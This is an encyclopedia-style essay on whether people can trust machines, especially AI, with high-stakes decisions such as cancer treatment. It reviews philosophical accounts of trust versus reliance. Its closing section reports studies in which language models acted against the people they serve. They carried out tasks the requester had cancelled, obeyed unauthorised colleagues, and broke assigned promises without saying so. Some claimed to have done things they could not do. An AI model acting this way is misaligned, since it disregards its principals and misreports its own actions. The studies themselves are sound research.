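# Trusting machines with high-stakes decisions, and whether trust needs a human being

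## What it means to trust a machine with a serious decision

Research on trust in machines, which spans philosophy, psychology, engineering and law, examines what happens when people leave a task to a device or program and stand to lose something if the result is wrong. Early work dealt largely with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Much of the current debate is about AI systems and high-stakes decisions, those in which an error causes grave or irreversible harm to someone. Many people say they would accept such a decision from a machine only if a human were involved. Researchers disagree about whether that demand is reasonable, and the people who make it do not all want the same thing.

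Engineers usually speak of automation, a wider term than AI. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See, defines it as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition covers both an autopilot and an AI program that recommends a drug.

### A patient and a program

Consider a woman with colon cancer whose hospital has a program that will choose her treatment, including the drugs, their doses and their order. Among comparable past patients, those who received the treatment the program chose lived longer and had fewer severe side effects than those who received the treatment her doctor chose. She knows this, but she still has to agree to the plan, and she would feel easier if a person were involved.

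Her case is high-stakes because a wrong choice could kill her. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) reviews AI programs that carry out medical tasks in several steps. It rates proposing treatments as potentially more harmful than retrieving information, and recommends that such programs support teams of specialists instead of replacing them.

Some programs already diagnose more accurately than doctors in tests. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. There is less evidence on choosing treatments, but researchers are building programs for that too. *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes one called GatorOnco, developed with data from 395 patients of the University of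 Florida's health system. Part of the motive is that oncologists must keep up with changing guidance. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes guidelines for cancer care, made 241 updates across 88 guidelines in 2024.

In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) ran seven AI set-ups on 72 real breast cancer cases and marked the answers against 1,147 criteria written for those cases. The best set-up scored 0.594, and the researchers judged such systems not good enough for clinical use without supervision.

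It is also hard to say what counts as a good record. Many studies report how often a program agrees with a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists decide a patient's treatment. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a systematic review of those studies, warns that a program can agree with a board and still be wrong, because boards differ and make mistakes. It recommends measuring survival, side effects and quality of life.

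The patient's program therefore has a stronger record than published research has yet established for a real one. That record sets aside the simplest explanation of her unease, which is that the program might be worse than her doctor. Her unease could still be rational, because the record is an average over many people and the program's data may leave out something important about her. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* found that boards overruled programs for sound reasons that were missing from the data, such as another illness, a bad reaction to an earlier drug or the patient's own wishes.

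### Three questions about trust

Her unease could come from any of three doubts, and each calls for a different kind of answer.

A patient may doubt that anyone can trust a machine at all, which is a question about the concept of trust. Most philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance. To rely on someone or something is to act on the supposition that they will do what you need, as people do with alarm clocks. Trust, on this view, also requires an extra factor, such as goodwill in the one trusted. If a program cannot supply that factor, the patient can rely on it but cannot trust it, however accurate it becomes.

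The patient may accept that trust in a machine is possible but doubt that it is warranted in this case, which is a question about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes two senses of "warranted". Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. If the patient has read careful trials of the program, but a faulty update corrupted it last night, her trust is justified but not well-grounded. Another patient who trusts a sound program because she likes the hospital's logo has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

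Whether people actually trust AI systems is a question for psychology. The psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that even if trust in AI is a conceptual mistake, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". A philosopher could reply that the participants were using "trust" loosely, but the finding still shows that ordinary speakers put AI in a different class from other objects they depend on.

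Much confusion comes from answering one of these doubts with evidence about another. A hospital that publishes its program's error rates gives a patient a reason to think the program is reliable, but this doesn't address her objection if it is that a program cannot care whether she lives. Similarly, a survey in which most people rejected the program would not show that it was dangerous.

### Two working definitions

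Researchers call the person who trusts the "trustor" and the person or thing trusted the "trustee". Trust usually also involves a particular task. The patient may trust her doctor to operate but not to give investment advice, and she may trust the program to choose a drug but not to judge how much pain she should accept for a few more months of life. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a trustee deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it.

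Trust also involves vulnerability. The person who trusts has something to lose and cannot be sure of keeping it. If the patient could check every step of the program's work and undo any error without harm, she would have little need to trust it.

Two definitions dominate research on trust in AI. The older comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a 1995 paper about people at work by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. It defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor accepts this vulnerability because she expects that party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can check or control what it does. Lee and See, writing about machines as well as people, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.

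The definitions differ over who can be a trustee. Mayer and colleagues require an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition". In their example, a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Under this definition, the patient can trust her program, as she can her doctor, only if she perceives it as acting with volition. Two patients with the same program and the same prospects could therefore differ, one trusting it and the other only taking a risk.

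Lee and See define trust so that the trusted "agent" can be a person or a piece of automation. That is sensible for engineers who want to know why pilots switch an autopilot on or off. But it doesn't answer a philosopher who denies that trust in a machine is possible, because the definition assumes that it is.

### Attitude, intention and behaviour

The two definitions also place trust at different stages of a decision. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs lead to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to behaviour. The patient believes that the program has a good record, forms a favourable attitude towards it, becomes willing to accept its choice, and finally takes the drug. Lee and See use "trust" for the attitude, while Mayer and colleagues use it for the willingness. Both distinguish trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of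 taking the drug.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) try to join the two definitions in *Trust Us*, using the example of a driver who praises a navigation system but takes the usual road. In their model, the driver weighs a favourable attitude to the system against the gains and losses expected without it, and is then willing or unwilling to follow the suggested route. Applied to the patient, the model implies that her opinion of the program does not settle what she will do. She may think well of it but refuse because she thinks even better of her doctor, or think poorly of it but accept because her doctor has already made a serious mistake.

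Wisniewski and colleagues equate the attitude Lee and See describe with what Mayer and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness, but the two match only approximately. Everett and colleagues observe that people's ratings of an AI system's ability do not perfectly match how much they report trusting it, partly because some people are more inclined to trust than others.

People's behaviour can differ from both their attitude and their intention. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Mayer and colleagues note that people may also cooperate without trust when they lack an alternative. If the only cancer hospital within reach uses the program, a patient may take its treatment even though she thoroughly distrusts the program, and the hospital's records will look the same as if she had trusted it.

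A study's findings about trust depend on what it measures. A questionnaire records the attitudes or intentions people report, while a log of use records their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Someone who saw only the questionnaire answers would have expected participants to discount the machine's advice.

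### What "a human element" can mean

Human involvement in an automated decision is usually called "human in the loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes it as building human oversight into an AI system's decisions, and finds that some set-ups work better than others. The phrase leaves open what the human is there to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who require a human rarely specify the job. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, protecting dignity, slowing the process down and preserving employment. For someone in the patient's position, five meanings matter most.

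A person may make the decision with the machine's advice. An oncologist, for example, reads the program's recommendation, considers it along with everything else and chooses. Crootof and colleagues describe clinical software designed this way, in which the physician keeps the final authority and the responsibility that comes with it.

A person may instead review the program's choice, which goes ahead unless someone changes or stops it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that blood transfusions will be available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a physician who knows about the refusal can correct it.

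When a program chooses a patient's treatment, a person may explain the decision and listen to her. This can matter to her even if the plan doesn't change, because she may want reasons, or want another person to hear what the illness has done to her life. But someone who doesn't know how the program made its choice can offer plausible medical reasons that may not be why the program chose the treatment.

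Somebody may answer for the result, which means giving reasons for it, taking blame and making amends. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold a person responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. They contrast such a person with a "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who takes the blame without having had any real control.

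Finally, people may be involved as the machine's makers and inspectors. They select the data, test the program, approve it for use and can withdraw it, without needing to know who the patient is. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, describes the many such choices that go into an AI product and proposes shifting liability towards the people who make them.

The five can come apart completely. Each arrangement below gives the patient one kind of human involvement and withholds the other four.

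| What the patient gets | How her hospital might arrange it |
|---|---|
| A person decides with the machine's advice | An anonymous panel reads the program's advice and picks her treatment. It gives no reasons and bears no liability. The program's maker has closed, and nobody inspects the program. |
| A person reviews the machine | The program prescribes, and a pharmacist she never meets can cancel the order. The pharmacist bears no blame for letting a bad order through, and the program has no maker or inspector behind it. |
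| A person explains and listens | A nurse goes through the plan with her and hears her fears. The nurse cannot change the plan, and nobody checks it or takes responsibility for it. |
| A person answers for the result | The hospital's director sees no plans beforehand and meets no patients, but must account for any plan that does harm, apologise and pay compensation. Nobody inspects the program. |
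| People stand behind the machine | Engineers have tested the program, and inspectors can withdraw it. Nobody looks at her plan or discusses it with her, and contracts shield everyone from claims. |

In ordinary cancer care, one oncologist often chooses the treatment, explains it and is accountable for the result, so patients rarely have to ask which of these roles they value. They do have to ask when a program chooses the treatment. A pharmacist who can cancel the prescription will not help a patient who wants someone to talk to, and a sympathetic nurse who cannot change the prescription will not protect a patient from an error that the program's data cannot reveal.

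## What separates trust from reliance

A patient who doubts that she can trust a machine at all must have at least a vague idea of what trust adds to reliance. Philosophers have tried to say exactly what it adds, mostly by studying trust between people. Their answers differ in how much they require of the trusted party.

### Disappointment and betrayal

Much of the modern debate goes back to Baier (1986), who argued in *Trust and Antitrust* that people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. If someone poisons the food in a shop, customers with nowhere else to buy it can rely on new security guards to deter another poisoning, but they no longer count on their fellow shoppers' goodwill. Those who merely rely may be disappointed, but those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down".

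An alarm clock that fails to ring may make its owner miss a flight, but it hasn't betrayed her. People can also merely rely on another person, so the lack of betrayal is not simply due to the clock being a thing. In Baier's example, the philosopher Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Pettit (2004) applies the point to drivers, doctors and police officers, arguing that we can rationally rely on them without treating them as trustworthy.

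The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case from the philosopher Richard Holton. A confidence trickster who asks a kind woman for money relies on her goodwill without trusting her. If she refuses, his plan fails, but she has not betrayed him.

### Trust as a forecast

Some theorists hold that trusting someone is just relying on them because you think the risk is low. The philosopher Karen Jones calls these risk-assessment views. On such views, a person's motives matter only as evidence of what they will do. One advantage of these views is that they address the question people usually face, which is whether someone will do what they need. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, takes from Bernard Williams four motives for cooperating: fear of sanctions, self-interest, valuing cooperation and valuing friendly relations. Evidence of any of these can help predict whether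 someone will cooperate.

Critics object that we can stop trusting someone while still expecting them to act the same way. Baier imagines a husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife, believing that she wants roughly what he wants for them. Later he concludes that she keeps to the arrangement only because she fears punishment. He may be as sure as ever of what she will do, but in Baier's view his trust has deteriorated into reliance on a threat. If he is sensible, he will now leave almost nothing to her judgement, because she could use any freedom to work against him unnoticed.

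A defender of the risk-assessment view could fairly reply that the husband has only made a more detailed forecast, one that covers what his wife would do unobserved. But Kant's neighbours forecast his walks very well, so the view still implies that they trusted him, and it loses the distinction between trust and reliance.

One compromise is to accept two senses of "trust". *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Faulkner's version. "Predictive trust" is relying on someone and believing that they will do what they are relied on to do. If they don't, the truster is only disappointed. "Affective trust" adds the expectation that they ought to do it and will do it for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed.

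### The trustee's motive

Many philosophers who want to preserve the distinction look for it in the trustee's reasons for acting. The political scientist Russell Hardin found it in a kind of self-interest. On his 2002 account, I trust you when I expect you to look after my interests because you want our relationship to continue. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, since my interests have become part of yours. It explains why Kant's neighbours did not trust him to take his walk, since he did not take it for their benefit.

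Hardin's account works well for people who know little about each other. A driver does not need to know whether a mechanic is kind if she knows that he wants her to come back. The account works less well when people will never meet again. Faulkner illustrates this with the Trust Game, an experiment in which an investor can send some or all of a sum of money to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, perhaps by four, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the two will play again, the second player has a selfish reason to share, because a cheated investor will send nothing next time. In a single round the second player has no such reason, yet people mostly cooperate even when they know nothing about each other.

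The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a more damaging case. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. On Hardin's account he is trustworthy, since he looks after enough of their interests to make the relationship last. But he is only reliable, and the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he employed them. Hardin could reply that the employer neglects their interest in not being objectified. But as long as they don't find out, this neglect doesn't endanger the relationship, so wanting the relationship to last gives him no reason to stop.

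Baier proposes goodwill as the extra factor that separates trust from reliance. People who trust someone let that person look after something they care about, allow some discretion over how to do it, and are confident that he or she will not use the opportunity to harm them. When Baier lets a plumber into her basement, she doesn't list the methods he may use or make him promise not to plant explosives. She couldn't foresee everything such a list would have to cover, so she takes his expertise and lack of ill will for granted. Goodwill also explains the particular hurt of betrayal, because the victim loses whatever was at stake and also learns that the other person did not care as she had supposed.

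But people also seem to trust without assuming goodwill. A tourist can trust a stranger's directions without thinking the stranger feels anything for her. Baier allows that goodwill may be minimal, and Jones, in her early work, used the word to cover benevolence and conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. Jones later gave this up because a term that broad means little more than "some positive motive". If goodwill means friendly feeling, then people often trust without assuming it, and if it means any decent motive, the goodwill account hardly explains what trust is.

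Relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust either, since a trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Trust can also be unwelcome. A woman may be pleased that an acquaintance thinks she is kind, but still resent his counting on her to look after his dog every weekend.

In 1996 Jones added a condition that accounts for such resentment. The trustor must also expect the trustee to be "favorably moved by the thought" that the trustor is counting on her. In later work, Jones replaces goodwill with this idea altogether. A trustworthy person treats being counted on as a compelling reason to do what the other person needs. She may act from love, duty or conscientiousness, but not from indifference or ill will, because an indifferent person is unlikely to see someone's dependence as a reason to do anything.

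This seems to require that the trustee know about the trust. Baier describes walking into lonely library stacks and trusting the strangers there to be looking for books, not victims. The strangers don't know she is trusting them. A defender could reply that they need only be disposed to respond if they knew. But Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, who hold a similar view, require the trustor to make her reliance clear, which excludes much of the silent, everyday trust Baier wanted to explain.

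### What the trustor is entitled to expect

Holton (1994) defines trust by the attitude of the person who trusts. On his account, to trust people is to treat them as responsible for what they do, which he calls taking a participant stance, and to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail. The alarm clock's owner, Kant's neighbours and the trickster all rely on something or someone without being ready to feel betrayed, so the account can class these cases as reliance without trust and needs no theory of motives to do so.

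Holton describes a reaction but fails to say when it is justified. If a friend doesn't turn up because of an accident, it would be wrong to feel betrayed. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, her partner could come to rely on her to cook dinner every night and see her throughout as a responsible person. But if she has never wanted dinner to be a matter of trust between them, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed when she doesn't cook. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* adds that someone who defines trust as openness to betrayal still has to explain what betrayal is.

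Margaret Urban Walker responds by replacing the feeling with an entitlement. On her account, people who trust expect others to act as they should, not merely as they probably will. The people they trust may act from pride in their role, an impersonal sense of obligation or even fear of penalties. Walker therefore considers fear compatible with trustworthiness, although in Baier's example of the marriage it reduced trust to reliance.

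Hawley argues that the entitlement comes from a commitment. On this account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and you eat what is left. You rely on him, but if he brings less one day, he hasn't wronged you. If the two of you have been planning your lunches together, he has something like a commitment, and you could reasonably expect an apology. Commitments in Hawley's sense can be explicit or implicit, come with a job, or even be unwelcome, and the trusted person's reasons for meeting them don't matter.

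Because motives don't matter, the account extends easily to people we will never know well. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) applies it to politicians and officials, whom citizens can judge by whether they fulfil their commitments. The account also explains distrust. Lewendon-Evans counts this among its distinctive features in a review of Hawley's 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*. If you don't ask a colleague for help because she is busy, you aren't insulting her. But if you refuse to rely on a man who has promised to help because he is careless, you distrust him, even if you don't doubt his good intentions. An account based on goodwill would seem to imply that to distrust him, you must think he wishes you harm.

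Andrew Kirton's counterexample involves an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. Navy rescuers were committed to saving officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment, and felt betrayed when they kept it. Hawley's defenders could say that the rescuers had a deeper commitment to save whoever was in most danger. They may be right, but if they can always find an implicit commitment to fit the case, no one can use the account to work out in advance what they are entitled to expect.

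### Doubts about betrayal as the test

Many philosophers who cite Baier treat the possibility of betrayal as what distinguishes trust from reliance, and leave out her qualification, "or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that the omission matters because people can break someone's trust without betraying it. A falling climber whose partner has dropped the rope will not think of betrayal. A journal editor whose author misses a deadline may be annoyed or resentful, but would have grounds for feeling betrayed only if the author had sent the promised paper to a rival journal. The difference is loyalty, a commitment to one side over another. A getaway driver lets her gang down if she fails to bring the car, but betrays it if she informs the police.

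The paper proposes that trust is reliance within a joint activity, in which each person does their part on the assumption that the others will do theirs. On this view, there was no trust between Kant and his neighbours because they were not doing anything together. The proposal requires a very broad idea of cooperation, since the paper counts even a surrendering soldier and the enemy who holds his fire as collaborators. But the paper's examples of broken trust without betrayal are convincing even if one rejects the proposal.

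Therapeutic trust is another difficulty. Parents may lend a teenager the car while believing that he could well misuse it, hoping that being given responsibility will make him more responsible. If he dents it, they will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed. The case is also a problem for risk-assessment views, because the parents don't expect him to use the car well. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* answers that the parents act trustingly without having an attitude of trust. Similarly, a climber with nothing else to hold may grab the hand of a partner he doesn't trust.

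Hinchman (2017), in *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, argues that a broken promise can also disappoint trust without betraying it. Ben has promised two colleagues, Andres and Andrea, who is also his wife, that he will read the remaining job applications today. Then his and Andrea's child falls ill, and he has to take the child home. Hinchman thinks that Ben owes Andres an apology but not Andrea. If Ben had stayed to read, Andrea would have had to go home instead, which would have wrecked the plans that his promise was meant to help. Of the forms of trust between people that Hinchman considers, only trust in a promise allows this kind of case, though he finds a parallel in how people trust their own intentions.

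Hinchman also describes the reverse. A hiker asks his companion to carry a leaf he likes. She keeps it safe, but only to shut him up, and privately thinks him an idiot. The hiker gets what he relied on her for, yet Hinchman suggests that she has betrayed his trust. Not everyone will agree about so small a matter, but the example illustrates that people who trust also care about how others regard their needs, which a forecast of her behaviour would miss.

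Baier's full wording fits these cases better than the shortened version. Someone who has been let down has a complaint against a person who should have acted differently. That complaint is more than disappointment but can be much less than a sense of betrayal.

### Why checking can mean trusting less

If trust involves leaving something to another person's discretion, close supervision can replace it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone trusts a driver to go straight home after work, but then secretly follows him all the way. By following him, she seems to have stopped trusting him. Faulkner, quoting the social theorist Jon Elster, describes trust as lowering one's guard. A man who leaves his diary on a desk where his partner will see it trusts her not to read it, which would be unnecessary if he locked the diary away.

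Some precautions are compatible with trust. Parents who buy extra insurance before lending their teenage son the car can still trust him, because the insurance reduces what they would lose if he crashed without monitoring him or restricting what he does. If they followed him in a second car to make misconduct less likely, they would be relying on their own vigilance instead of trusting him. A little checking probably doesn't undermine trust, but philosophers have found it hard to say how much would.

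Supervision may still be wise when the stakes are high or the other person is unknown. Baier argued that not all trust deserves protection, and proposed asking whether a relationship of trust would survive if each person knew what the other was relying on. A husband who relies on his wife's fear would fail this test, because she would start looking for a way out once she understood what he was relying on. But Baier also compared trust to a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, and advised applying the test only where some distrust already exists.

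Accounts of trust require the trustee to be competent at the task, but philosophers still disagree about what trust involves beyond reliance. *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* (Shemmer, 2024) lists several disputed questions, including whether a trustworthy person must care directly about the trustor and whether her motive must come from realising that someone trusts her. Some philosophers have concluded that trust takes several forms.

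| Account | What the trustee needs besides competence | Does the trustee's motive matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Enough willingness to make failure unlikely | Only as evidence of future behaviour |
| Encapsulated interest | A wish to continue the relationship that leads the trustee to look after the trustor's interests | Yes, it must be this wish |
| Goodwill | Goodwill towards the trustor or towards what the trustor cares about | Yes, it must be goodwill |
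| Responsiveness to being counted on | A readiness to treat the trustor's dependence as a compelling reason to act | Partly: many motives will do, but not indifference or ill will |
| Participant stance | Responsibility for his or her own actions, so that the trustor can sensibly feel betrayed | No particular motive |
| Commitment | A commitment to do the task, and behaviour that meets it | No |

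## The argument that a machine cannot be trusted

Several philosophers conclude from such accounts that trusting a machine is a mistake, however well the machine performs. Their arguments share a structure:

1. A trustee must have certain motives, hold commitments or be able to respond to being trusted.
2. Machines have no such motives or commitments and cannot respond to trust.
3. So people can only rely on machines, and it is a mistake to call this trust.

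The argument can establish at most that trust in a machine is misplaced. The victim of a con man really trusts him, although he has no goodwill towards her. In the same way, a patient who believed that her hospital's program cared about her could really trust it. If she knows that the program doesn't care and accepts its choice because of its record, she is relying on it rather than trusting it.

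### Ryan's five components

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) gives the most detailed version of the argument. He was responding to 2019 guidelines from a European Commission expert group, which called for AI technology to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan accepts that we can trust the people and perhaps the organisations, but argues that we cannot trust the technology.

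Ryan divides trust into five components. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes the trustee is competent to do it, is vulnerable to what the trustee does, may feel betrayed if the trustee fails, and has some view of the trustee's motive. AI can meet the first three. A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident that it will arrive, believe that it drives well, and be hurt if it doesn't. Many people lack this confidence, but he doesn't think that matters, since people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too.

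Ryan argues that AI cannot be trusted because it cannot betray anyone. He discusses an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists his attempts to take control. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that the robot has not betrayed him, because its programming meant it could not have done otherwise. Ryan takes the feeling as a sign of misplaced trust. Using Baier's weaker phrase, "let down", doesn't make the robot a trustee either, since we normally complain of being let down only by someone who could and should have acted differently.

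The fifth component, motive, separates three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a calculation about what the trustee will do, so neither motives nor betrayal matter. The affective account requires goodwill, and the normative account requires a commitment to the relationship with the trustor. AI meets every requirement of the rational account, but Ryan denies that this account describes trust. He notes that people make peace treaties with those who have terrible records and grant them amnesties. He also borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about someone's reliability but may still differ over whether to trust that person.

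Neither point is decisive. Someone who signs a treaty with an old enemy may simply be forecasting, based on what the enemy now stands to lose by breaking it. Two patients with the same evidence may choose differently because one has more to lose. Anyone who still thinks trust is a forecast can therefore accept everything Ryan reports about machines and keep trusting them.

On the affective account, the trustee must be moved by the trustor's dependence. Ryan argues that a program may imitate this but cannot consciously feel anything, so nothing it does matters to it. On the normative account, the trustee must understand what the trustor expects, be free to decide whether to do it, and be a suitable target for blame. For example, a man who has promised to keep a friend's secret should go to the police if he learns that the secret is a kidnapping. In Ryan's view, a program cannot be morally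 responsible for such a choice, so the responsibility lies with the people who make and use it.

### Medicine and the purpose of trust

Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, published the same year, applies a similar argument to doctors and patients. If a doctor uses a program as she would use a stethoscope, her patients depend on its accuracy but still trust her judgement. But if the program became better than doctors at diagnosis and at choosing treatments, doctors would be obliged to defer to it, and patients would depend on something that has no motives and cannot bear obligations. Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. He imagines a man whose GP has supported him through a painful chronic illness for 15 years, and worries that patients will lose relationships like this one.

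That loss is less certain than the argument implies. A GP who accepts the program's diagnosis can still help her patient decide what to do about it, and the patient can trust her to speak up when the program's advice doesn't suit him.

Hatherley also holds that a patient's trust gives the clinician an obligation. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. He refuses it, and trusts his clinician not to tell his wife that it was an option. Mainz doubts that this trust morally obliges the clinician to keep quiet. Mainz may be right, but the argument about machines doesn't depend on whether trust creates obligations. Clinicians have obligations that come with their job, whether or not anyone trusts them, and Hatherley holds that a program cannot have obligations from any source.

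In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, the philosopher Pepijn Al (2023) draws on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson to argue that the purpose of trust is to make it safer to depend on other people, which works because people can respond to being trusted. In a summary of the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he gives the example of a trustworthy friend who keeps a secret because someone has trusted her with it. Trusting a car, by contrast, doesn't make it less likely to break down, and YouTube's algorithm won't recommend better videos to people who trust it.

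This argument is stronger than one that rests on feelings, because it can be tested. It implies that a machine could be trusted only if it behaved differently because someone was counting on it.

### Institutions and animals

The first premise seems too strict, because people also speak of trusting courts, hospitals and dogs. Pepijn Al replies that these can respond to trust as well. A hospital acts through its staff, and he thinks it would not be trustworthy if they were indifferent to patients' trust, even if the care was perfect. A trustworthy dog responds to its owner's trust, unlike a parrot that merely talks on command.

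The claim about hospitals is debatable. On Hawley's account, which ignores motives, a hospital that always met its commitments would be trustworthy however its staff felt. Ryan would reject the claim about dogs. He thinks he can be disappointed but not betrayed if his dog tears up the couch, because he only relies on the dog, as he does on lifts and computers.

Trust in dogs is a problem for Ryan's version of the argument. Many owners would say they trust a dog with their children, and would mean more than that it has behaved well so far. If they are right, a trustee needn't understand obligations or be open to moral blame. Ryan's view implies that a great deal of ordinary talk about trust is mistaken, in which case people's talk of trusting AI is no special cause for concern.

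Perhaps a machine could instead be trusted as part of a larger group. Tavani and Jeff Buechner defend this idea by pointing to the trust people place in communities and organisations. They observe that a passenger who gets bad service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan thinks the example counts against them, because if the passenger trusts the airline and not its individual staff, the passenger doesn't trust its software either. Similarly, eBay's users trust the company to deal with fraud, but only rely on its website.

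### Minimal agency

Other philosophers dispute the second premise. They hold that AI systems have a minimal form of agency or intention, or that they can bear commitments. In their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) place work by Chen, by Lewis and Marsh, and by Starke and colleagues in this group.

*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Starke and colleagues, who build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a thing's behaviour by its physical make-up, its design or the beliefs and goals we attribute to it. They assess a medical AI system on its reliability (whether it works under the specified conditions), its competence (how well it does a particular task) and the "intentions" its developers have put into it. The user has to ask whether those intentions are compatible with her own.

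It is sensible for a patient to ask this, because a program designed to save the hospital money might choose a cheaper drug than one designed to prolong her life, even if both work as intended. But she mainly learns from the answer about the people who commissioned the program. A thermostat also has an aim that its makers gave it, and nobody thinks it wishes us well. To rebut the second premise directly, a defender of minimal agency would have to explain why a more complicated aim of this kind amounts to a motive or a commitment of the system's own.

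Durán and Pozzi think it is unwarranted to attribute human emotions and agency to AI systems. But minimal agency was meant to be less than human agency, so the dispute is over how much of a human trustee's mind the extra factor requires. Pepijn Al's version requires the least, and language models pose the greatest challenge to it.

### Language models that promise and apologise

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. Pepijn Al limits his conclusion in the same way. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, don't fit that description well. They can discuss almost any subject, and they give reasons, make promises and apologise, as trustees do.

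A language model also differs from a car in that it can react to trust. If a user writes that she is counting on it, those words become part of the model's input and can change its answer. That effect alone doesn't meet Jones's requirement that the user's dependence be a compelling reason for the model to act. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It argues that chatbots adapt to what users write but do not reflect on norms and change their conduct accordingly.

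One sign that a promiser treats a promise as a reason to act is that they keep track of who can cancel it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this in simulated office chats. An AI assistant promised one member of a team to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda was final. Then someone told it not to. Only the person who had asked, or someone authorised by that person or the employer, was entitled to release the assistant from its promise.

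The six models made opposite mistakes. In 69% of runs, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, acknowledged a cancellation from the person who had asked for the task, then carried out the task anyway. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but in 83% of runs it dropped the task it had promised to do when an ordinary colleague told it to, mostly without asking anyone. When Wei and colleagues added a paragraph stating who could cancel a request, the share of cases that GPT-6.1 Sol handled entirely correctly rose from 50% to 81%.

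These results don't fully support either side. Unlike a car, which doesn't distinguish between the people who depend on it, GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with the person it had promised when a colleague only hinted that the task was unnecessary. It wrongly deferred to a direct instruction, but an easygoing human assistant might make the same mistake over a meeting room. However, the model needed a written rule to act on something most adults understand about promises, and following the rule doesn't prove that the promise itself mattered to it.

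*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which keeping a promise conflicted with a model's own score. The researchers told nine models what they had publicly announced they would do, then let them choose in private what to do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and in most such cases their written reasoning did not acknowledge breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not broken promises of their own making, and a person handed a promise in a game might not feel bound by it either. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested.

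Some promises fail simply because the machine cannot carry them out. A chatbot that offers to remind a user about the rent tomorrow may be unable to do anything until she writes again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests of this sort. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open models promised the impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also graded the answers. Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote to them nearly halved their failures.

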